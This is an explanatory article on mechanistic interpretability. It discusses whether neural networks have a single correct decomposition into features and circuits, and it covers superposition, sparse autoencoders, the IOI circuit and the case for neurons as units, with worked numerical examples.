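# Indeterminacy in decomposing neural networks into features and circuits

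## Networks, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers divide the network into parts, work out what each part does, and try to show that the parts together account for the network's behaviour. The parts are usually features, which are roughly the things a network represents, and circuits, which are connected pieces that do a particular job. Researchers have many ways of finding these, and they disagree about whether a network has one correct set of parts or whether several quite different sets can be equally good.

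### What is inside a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Training sets some of these numbers, the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes the others, the activations, anew for each input. The activations at one point in the network form a list that can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The calculation runs in layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

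Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer reads from that vector and adds its result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers communicate. A layer's result stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

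Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. An attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. Some of a head's weights determine which tokens it takes information from (the tokens it "attends to"), and others determine what it copies. An MLP processes each token separately. It maps the stream to a larger number of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream, applies the nonlinear function to each neuron, and writes the result back to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score, a logit, for each possible next token. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it.

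### Why researchers want parts, and why neurons disappointed them

A model has too many possible states for anyone to understand it by going through them, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argues that making sense of these states requires decomposing the activations into pieces that people can understand separately. With a good decomposition, an engineer could also monitor a worrying feature, turn it down to change the model's behaviour predictably, or check whether the model used a particular property of the input to reach its answer.

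The residual stream has no obvious division into parts. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so its individual coordinates have no special standing. Neurons do have some special standing because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so they were the natural first candidates for the parts of a network.

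Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for several years most of them took polysemantic neurons as a reason to look for features somewhere other than in individual neurons.

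The verdict against neurons is now in dispute. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons may yet recover their place, but their bad reputation is the reason the field built the tools it has mostly used since 2023.

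### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

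In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. They varied the features' sparsity, meaning how rarely each was active. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

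In the pentagon, neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour's direction gives about 0.31, and a reading along either of the two farther directions gives about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31. But if both neighbours of a feature are active at strength 1, their sum is the same vector that the feature would produce alone at strength 0.62, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the vector. Sparsity makes such collisions rare enough to tolerate. If each feature is active one time in a hundred, independently of the rest, any given pair is active together one time in ten thousand.

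Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that either fires or does not. Inputs come in four equally common types, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for one type only, the model predicts that type's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two types, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two types, although nothing here is in superposition.

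### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap in this way, one has to recover them from the activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the first one's activations. Call one such activation vector $x$. The SAE's encoder multiplies it by a weight matrix $W_e$ and applies a ReLU, which yields one non-negative number for each entry in a long list:

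$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and each $d_i$ is a direction of length one. The list of directions is the dictionary, and one entry together with its activation $f_i$ is a latent. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over a great many activations,

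$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activity of the latents, and the researcher chooses its weight $\lambda$. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and an SAE has three latents, whose directions point 120 degrees apart: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, and the offsets are zero. For the activation $x = (2, 0.3)$, the encoder computes 2, −0.74 and −1.26, which the ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns $2d_1 = (2, 0)$, which is off by 0.3 in the second coordinate, so the squared error is 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds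 0.2, and the loss is 0.29.

The three directions in this example sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three latent activations doesn't change the reconstruction. Activations of 3, 1 and 1 therefore give the same reconstruction as 2, 0 and 0, as do 4, 2 and 2. Reconstruction error is the same for all of these descriptions, but the sparsity penalty differs, and 3, 1 and 1 has a loss of 0.59. The answer "only the first latent is active" therefore depends on a preference for sparse descriptions, which researchers build in because they expect the real features to be sparse. They have reasons to expect this, including superposition, but the SAE would return an answer even if the real features were not sparse.

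Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

### Circuits and how to test them

Features are supposed to explain what a network represents at a given point in its computation. To explain how the network gets from input to output, researchers treat the whole computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and look for a circuit, which is a subgraph responsible for a particular behaviour. The standard worked example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".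 The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's average score was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Ablation is a blunt way to find out which components matter. It removes a component's contribution and measures the effect on the score. Setting the component's output to zero may disrupt later components that rely on its usual average, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced the output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

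Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on the original sentence and save its activations, then run it on a corrupted sentence in which, say, Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". During this second run, they replace one head's output with its saved value. If the answer changes back to "Mary", that output was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising. Noising instead patches an output from the corrupted run into the original run, to test whether the component was necessary.

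Restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results. When a behaviour needs both components A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. When either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone has no visible effect. The choice of corrupted sentence also matters, because patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Changing who gives the drink picks out components that carry the identity and position of the indirect object. Putting new names into the same grammatical pattern picks out the places where the model holds the names.

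Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant that changes a component's effect only along chosen connections. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and its core works roughly as follows. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

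With every head outside the circuit ablated, the score fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, an impressive level of faithfulness for a hand-built explanation. Ablating all the Name Movers at once lowered the score by only 5%, because other heads, which the researchers named Backup Name Movers, took over the copying. That ablation alone would have suggested that the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer hardly matter. A smaller circuit without the backups came even closer to the full model's average score, within 0.1, so faithfulness alone is not enough to choose between competing circuits for the same task. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model should still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of them, revealed little difference,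 but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two scores differ by as much as 3.09.

The nodes of this circuit are attention heads because Wang and colleagues chose to work with heads. One can also build circuits from neurons or learned features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a sparse substitute for a model's MLPs and traced how its features affected one another on single prompts. In an 18-layer model, the largest substitute gave the same next token as the original in about half of their test cases. They warn that the substitute may produce the same output by different mechanisms. They also checked their circuits by perturbing features in the original model, and the results mostly matched predictions from the circuits.

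### Two senses of "feature"

Researchers use "feature" in two senses. It can mean something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, as when they write that weights connect features. It can also mean a property of the input that the network detects, such as a curve or a dog's head. The philosopher Iwan Williams described this confusion in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024) and proposed borrowing two terms from the philosophy of cognitive science, "vehicle" for the internal item and "content" for what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the two raise separate research questions. A researcher can know which direction plays a causal role in a network and still be wrong about what it represents.

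In the IOI circuit, the heads that detect a repeated name, such as "John", mainly pass the position of its first occurrence to the S-Inhibition Heads, although the natural guess is that they pass the name itself. Wang and colleagues already knew which outputs carried the information, and they tested its content by replacing those outputs with ones from other sentences. Outputs from sentences that differed in the position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in score that came from patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop.

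That experiment assumed that heads were the units and settled a question about what they carry, but it could not show that heads were the right units. Much of the field aims to find units that come from the network itself. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this aim with the old metaphor of carving the network at its joints. But the methods return units whether or not those units are the network's own. An SAE fills a dictionary of whatever size the researcher chooses, and a single latent in a small dictionary is often replaced by several in a larger one. A circuit search returns a subgraph made of whatever nodes it started with. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, though they thought it suggestive that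 similar features turned up in different models.

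## What it means for a network to have determinate parts

Researchers who aim to carve a network at its joints assume that it has joints. Williams and colleagues call this assumption the One True Decomposition, meaning that a network has a single natural division into parts, whatever anyone wants to explain with it. They doubt the assumption and think the field adopted it without much examination. It would be false if a network had no separable parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that without modularity, meaning distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, there would be no functional units to separate. The assumption would also be false if a network had several equally good divisions, and most of the dispute is about this possibility.

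### Canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, offer a usable definition of determinate parts. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no different set would do as well), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). More optimistically, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, under certain conditions, a list of atomic features is unique up to reordering, but they note that the theorem does not prove that such features exist.

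A set of units can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other two. Leask and colleagues use an example with coloured shapes. Suppose every input shows one of three colours and one of three shapes, and the network's activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. All six directions have length one and are at right angles to one another.

A list with red, green, blue, circle and square is incomplete, because it has no entry for triangles. It may have no other flaw, since its entries are as simple as they can be and a method might return the same five every time. Peng and colleagues propose a theory in which a small dictionary is expected to be incomplete in this way, recovering the most common atoms and missing the rest.

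A list with one entry for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", covers every input. If only one entry may be active at a time, it is the only list that does so, apart from the lengths of its entries. But it isn't atomic, since "blue square" is "blue" plus "square". Yet the usual SAE loss is lower for this list than for one with separate colors and shapes. Describing a blue square with two separate latents takes an activation of 1 for each, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is perfect either way. Leask and colleagues found that latents in large dictionaries often break up in this way, such as one for Einstein that split into pieces including "scientist" and "Germany".

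Whether a decomposition is unique is easier to isolate in a logic circuit. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. One circuit computes it by checking that at least one input is true, checking that they are not both true, and combining the answers with AND. Another checks for "A but not B", checks for "B but not A", and combines the answers with OR. Each circuit computes the whole function with three two-input gates. The two circuits have different sets of parts, even though no gate in either one divides into smaller gates.

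The gates are atomic only as gates, since an engineer could take one apart into transistors. Similarly, an attention head can be a single node in a circuit of heads and still write many different directions to the residual stream. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and circuit components among the things researchers call features. Anyone who claims that a network has atomic parts therefore has to say what kind of part they mean, and anyone who believes in the One True Decomposition also has to explain why that kind is privileged.

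### Four ways to end up with more than one answer

Leask and colleagues showed that SAEs do not find canonical units, but they remain uncertain whether such units exist. Their caution is right, because finding several decompositions instead of one can mean different things.

Apparent indeterminacy may be a case of underdetermination, in which there is a correct answer but the available evidence doesn't reveal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example. If you know only that you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, you can rule out six oranges, but you can't tell whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. A receipt would settle it. A similar problem arose when ablating the IOI circuit's Name Mover Heads had only a small effect on the score. The prediction that ablation would ruin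 the score assumed that nothing would compensate. The score alone could not show whether the heads were unimportant or the assumption was wrong, so researchers had to look at what the other heads did.

An indeterminate question has no correct answer. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that translation is indeterminate in this sense. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his example of a linguist studying an unknown language, whose speakers agree to "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit-part". The two are always present together, so the speakers' agreement fits both meanings. Noam Chomsky objected that this is ordinary underdetermination, which nobody takes to show that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translations could still differ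 even if we knew the whole truth about nature, and that nothing would then be left to make one of them correct.

The clearest case of indeterminacy in a transformer is the choice of coordinates for the residual stream. Every rotation works equally well, and there is no fact about which one is correct. Quine's reasoning also has more force for networks than for most things, because researchers can read every weight and record any activation. If two decompositions fit all of that data equally well, missing measurements cannot be the reason. But concluding that there is no fact about which is correct also requires Quine's premise that a fixed body of facts must settle the question if anything does. Someone who believes that networks have true parts can ask to add other facts, such as the training history, before conceding.

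Non-identifiability is a narrower matter. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as identifiable if it is the only one that is valid under fixed standards. If the only standard is that a circuit must compute XOR, both sets of gates meet it, which proves that the standard does not identify a circuit. Whether a given network uses either set is still open. A stricter standard might leave only one valid explanation, although Méloux and colleagues found many even under the strict causal tests that the field uses. A single valid explanation may also not be the one researchers want. The nine coloured shapes were the only answer that gave one active entry per input, but they were the wrong kind of unit.

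*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces several practical failures to non-identifiability. Explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge on new data, and searching a larger space of explanations makes it more likely that a spurious one will fit. The paper also warns that identifiability is so far only an analogy here, because nobody has formalised interpretability as a statistical inference problem.

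Finally, the answers may be compatible descriptions at different levels. A neuroscientist can explain a reflex by the firing of neurons, and explain the firing by the opening of ion channels. Similarly, one can describe the IOI circuit's S-Inhibition Heads as steering attention away from the repeated name, or write out the matrix multiplications by which each head does it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also treats neurons, features, circuits and patterns across whole populations of neurons as compatible descriptions, but still asks researchers to test the level they have chosen. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, experimenters could decode which task an animal was doing even after leaving out the neurons individually selective for it, so an account based on those neurons alone would have missed part of the organisation.

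The same finding can fit all four diagnoses. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. These results leave open whether the network has one base64 feature or three.

| Diagnosis | What it would mean for base64 | What to do about it |
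|---|---|---|
| Underdetermination | The network has one feature or it has three, and the tests so far fit both | Run a better experiment |
| Non-identifiability | The standards for a good dictionary accept both | Look for a stricter standard, and defend it |
| Compatible levels | The network has a broad base64 feature, and narrower ones within it | Keep both descriptions |
| Indeterminacy | There is no fact about how many features there are | Choose whichever serves the purpose |

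Some of these can be true together. A standard may accept both dictionaries because it is a poor standard or because there is no further fact for a better one to detect. Researchers also mix up the terms. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues for the claim that SAE features are not a unique decomposition, and conclude that the features are "underdetermined" as mechanisms. That is fair if it means that SAE training does not settle what the mechanisms are. Showing that no other method could settle this would require a further argument. Williams and colleagues object to the opposite habit of treating splitting as a defect on the assumption that one correct dictionary exists.

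### When two decompositions are rivals

Two decompositions can differ without being incompatible. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible when they share an explanatory goal and a simplification strategy but propose different computational abstractions. The goal is the behaviour to explain, and the simplification strategy is how the explanation leaves things out, such as its level of detail. A computational abstraction is an algorithm together with a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. Explanations can therefore conflict by proposing different algorithms or by placing the same algorithm in different places in the network.

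By this test, many apparent disagreements are not real ones. In the IOI task, patching with different corrupted sentences picks out different components, but the resulting lists explain different things, so they don't conflict. Neither do a circuit of heads and a circuit of neurons, because they simplify the network differently. But two researchers do disagree if they both describe the same small network in logic gates and each attributes a different one of the two XOR circuits to it.

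The test probably finds too many conflicts over location. Networks duplicate work, as the Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit show. If each of two groups of neurons can carry out a step alone, then "this group is sufficient" is true of both, and the researchers disagree only if each claims that their group is the only place where the step happens. The test is also hard to apply to dictionaries of different sizes. The dictionaries with one base64 latent and with three are rivals unless dictionary size counts as part of the simplification strategy, and whoever applies the definition has to decide whether it does.

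Other differences are trivial on any view. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the network's function. In a ReLU network, one can also multiply a neuron's outward weights by a positive number and divide its inward weights by the same number, as *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes. Suppose a neuron has no offset, an inward weight of 2 and an outward weight of 3. An input of 5 becomes 10, passes through the ReLU unchanged and contributes 30. With weights of 1 and 6, it also contributes 30. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) calls a network's parameters identifiable if every other setting that computes the same function differs from them only by trivial symmetries. For feature directions, researchers usually treat differences in order, sign and scale as trivial.

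Quine faced a similar problem with scientific theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains, respelling one of a theory's terms throughout produces a technically different theory with the same predictions, and physics in German is technically a different theory from physics in English. Quine did not think such cases mattered, and looked for rival theories that one could not turn into each other by reinterpreting their terms. That standard would be too loose for the parts of a network, because it would treat every reversible change of coordinates as a mere respelling. A better standard counts two sets of parts as the same if they match one to one, and the parts in each pair are active on the same inputs and have the same effects, apart from sign and scale. By this standard, reordering or rescaling neurons does not change a network's parts.

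Some changes to a network's weights preserve its function but alter how much each neuron contributes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that ReLU networks can have "hidden" symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. In a simple case, two neurons receive the same input through the same inward weights, and their outward weights to the next neuron are 1 and 2. Changing these to 1.5 and 1.5 gives the same output, but the neurons now contribute equally. Researchers can look up which weights a trained network has, but they still have to divide them into parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that the weights together form a single vector with no obvious division.

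### One activation, two divisions

The smallest example of a substantive difference needs only two dimensions. Suppose a network's activation is (3, 1). One can divide it into "straight" parts:

$$(3,1) = 3\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1)$$

or into "diagonal" parts:

$$(3,1) = 2\,(1,1) + 1\,(1,-1)$$

Any activation $(a, b)$, including (3, 1), is exactly $a$ times (1, 0) plus $b$ times (0, 1). It is also exactly $\frac{a+b}{2}$ times (1, 1) plus $\frac{a-b}{2}$ times (1, −1), so reconstruction is equally accurate with either division, however much data is used. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same 45-degree rotation to show how neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles and no information is lost.

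A sparsity penalty can distinguish between the straight and diagonal divisions, but which has the lower average penalty depends on which activations are common in the data. With directions scaled to length one, as in an SAE, the activations for (3, 1) add up to 4 in straight parts and about 4.24 in diagonal parts, so the penalty is slightly lower for straight parts. For (3, 3), the totals are 6 and about 4.24, so the penalty is clearly lower for diagonal parts.

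Now suppose that later weights read this activation along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which means that each reader multiplies the activation by its own direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The readings are 4 and 2. The parts contribute to them as follows:

| Part | Reader along (1, 1) | Reader along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3(1, 0), straight | 3 | 3 |
| 1(0, 1), straight | 1 | −1 |
| 2(1, 1), diagonal | 4 | 0 |
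| 1(1, −1), diagonal | 0 | 2 |

Each diagonal part drives exactly one reader, so removing it sets that reader to zero and leaves the other unchanged. Removing either straight part changes both readers. One can still recover the 3 along (1, 0) from the activation, but neither reader uses it by itself. If the later weights instead read along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each straight part drives exactly one reader, and the diagonal parts no longer do. Causal role therefore narrows the choice between decompositions that reconstruct the activation equally well, provided one accepts a criterion such as "one part per reader".

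One sensible criterion counts a part for each direction that earlier neurons write along, and another counts a part for each direction that later weights read along. Suppose two earlier neurons write an activation, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), and the later weights read it along the diagonals. The first criterion then favours parts along the axes and the second favours parts along the diagonals, even though every causal connection in the network is known. One could defend the diagonal parts by arguing that what matters about a representation is how the network uses it. That may be right, but it is an argument about what should count as a part, and no further measurement of this network would settle it.

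The criterion also doesn't always yield a single answer. With two readers along different lines in a plane, it gives exactly one division, up to scale. The parts need not point the same way as the readers. For example, if the readers are along (1, 0) and (1, 1), the parts are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the activation becomes 3(1, −1) + 4(0, 1). With only one reader, there are many acceptable divisions. With three readers along different lines, there are none, because a part that drives only one reader would have to be at right angles to the other two, and only the zero vector is at right angles to two different lines in a plane. Transformers usually have too many readers in the same way, since an MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. A researcher would then have to loosen the criterion, perhaps by tolerating some cross-talk (the effect of a part on readers other than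 its own) or by grouping readers that respond to similar directions, and would have to choose how much cross-talk to tolerate or how similar the directions must be.

Dividing a layer by its readers also requires deciding what counts as one reader. The example used a single neuron's incoming weights, a natural choice for anyone who thinks neurons are real units of the network. Anyone who doubts that has to find the parts of the later layer before using them to divide the earlier one.

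## Neurons and directions as candidate parts

A network's architecture, the structure of its computation before training sets the weights, might already determine its parts. If the architecture treats some directions differently from others, those directions are better candidates for the parts than directions a researcher has to learn from data. Transformers have such directions in their MLPs but, at least in theory, not in the residual stream.

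### Where the axes matter

A line of algebra shows why rotating the stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Suppose an early layer writes to the stream by multiplying its result $h$ by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, and a later layer reads by multiplying the stream by $W_{\text{in}}$. The later layer receives $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}h$. Now pick any rotation $R$, whose reverse is $R^{\top}$, and replace the two matrices with $RW_{\text{out}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$. The later layer receives

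$$W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}RW_{\text{out}}h = W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}h$$

which is what it received before. The rotation cancels in the same way for every other pair of layers.

Neurons can't be rotated this way, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. If two neurons receive (3, −1), the ReLU outputs (3, 0), and a later weight that adds the two gets 3. If the input is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (2.83, 1.41). Both numbers are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (3, −1), which sums to 2. No change to the later weights can correct this for every input, because the ReLU now clips along the diagonals of the original space instead of its axes. The changes that do preserve the network's output are trivial, such as reordering the neurons.

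Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, follow Elhage and colleagues in calling axes like these a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with them but doesn't force them to. It does so by applying a function that a rotation would disrupt. Later weights add neurons together freely, so a pattern across many neurons can also carry information.

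The division into attention heads is part of the architecture, because each head computes its own attention pattern, though a single piece of computation may still spread over several heads. But the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary, since one can rotate the vectors it copies and undo the rotation in its output weights without changing its output.

Transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so rotating the stream can require some adjustments. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the stream by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't affect, but then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. One has to merge those numbers into the next weight matrix before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so one has to either keep that direction fixed or build the subtraction into the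 weights that write to the stream.

Trained models also depart from the theory. In March 2023, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reported that individual stream coordinates do have special significance in practice. Some coordinates have a far larger scale than others, as Caples and Neuhaus describe. Anthropic's researchers ruled out several causes and provisionally attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because it sets its step size separately for each coordinate. But someone could rotate the finished model so that no coordinates stand out, without changing what it computes. The unusual coordinates are evidence about how training went, and could matter to someone who thinks that training history helps determine a network's parts.

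### The case against neurons

For years the privileged status of neurons seemed to matter little, because people couldn't make sense of them. Bricken and colleagues accepted that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation but denied that it is a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata recalls that when they rated the neurons of their small model in 2023, on a scale up to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

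Superposition seemed to explain why neurons failed as candidate parts, and SAEs offered a way around the problem. Circuit analysis gave researchers another reason to move from neurons to directions. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical interpretable feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing features through neurons tends to produce circuits too large to handle.

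But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as the 45-degree rotation of two features showed. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists that case along with features that the network represents nonlinearly and representations that combine without any features. If the features are only rotated away from the neurons, rotating them back would be enough to recover them, and using a dictionary larger than the layer would be a mistake.

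The older view still has plenty of support. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the premise that many neurons are polysemantic, and groups the texts that strongly activate a neuron by meaning. In three open models, the resulting descriptions predicted activations better than descriptions written in a single pass. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) also describes each neuron as contributing to several features, in ways that depend on context.

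### A fairer comparison with SAEs

Part of the evidence against neurons came from circuit studies that, as Arora and colleagues noticed, had compared SAEs with the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neuron activations. A matrix called the down projection turns those activations into the output, which the MLP writes to the residual stream. The output's coordinates are therefore residual stream coordinates, which have no privileged status, and the fair comparison is with the activations before the down projection.

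They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, with a subject–verb agreement task. The model should continue "The parents" with "are", and the changed sentence "The parent" with "is". Some sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". As in the IOI task, the score is a difference in logits, here between the right and wrong verb forms. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

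To find the circuit, they estimated how much each neuron contributes to the score. If a neuron's activation is $v$ on the original sentence and $v'$ on the changed one, and $m$ is the score, the estimate is

$$(v - v') \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where the second factor, the gradient, is the change in score per unit of activation. A neuron that goes from 0.5 to 2 with a gradient of 0.4 gets 0.6. A gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps between the two sentences (ten, in this study). Arora and colleagues also tried RelP, which needs only one calculation. It takes the gradient on a simplified copy of the model, in which the attention patterns and the other nonlinear operations become fixed multipliers with the values they have on that particular sentence.

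They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, replaced everything else with its average activation in the original model, and measured how much of the score remained. They also checked the reverse, that ablating only the circuit hurt the score about as much as ablating everything. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. With integrated gradients, SAE latents kept a small lead over neurons. With RelP the lead disappeared, and about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at different token positions separately, did almost perfectly on both tests. The model has roughly 460,000 neurons. Tests on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family gave broadly similar results.

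This is a good result for neurons, though on a narrow grammatical task. The circuits are also less sparse in their connections. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 connections between those neurons to keep just over 80% of the score.

The result also leaves open whether neurons or latents are the right unit, because circuit size and accuracy can't distinguish them if both give equally small circuits that work equally well. Arora and colleagues argue for neurons on the grounds that they account for the MLP exactly, while a learned dictionary always leaves some error. But any full set of axes describes a vector exactly, as the straight and diagonal parts of (3, 1) did, so the argument for neurons also has to rely on their privileged status.

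Arora and colleagues' second experiment is more informative about what the parts do. They asked a chat version of the model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For the Dallas question, their method identified 257 neurons, and they chose 23 by hand that had especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing any other group also changed the top answer, except the group for the idea of a state. In most of the 50 questions, a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

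An earlier study of another model had found the same six groups using learned features. The match is less impressive because the researchers knew those categories when they did the hand-picking. Even so, the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas appeared both with neurons as nodes and with learned features, which is better evidence for the step than for either kind of node.

### Does each neuron have one job?

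Most current language models use gated neurons. Each multiplies two readings of the stream, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function and works roughly like a valve. If the valve reading is 1.5 after the nonlinear function, the activation is 3 when the other reading is 2 and −3 when it is −2. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Cammarata treats these as separate "poles" and estimates, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

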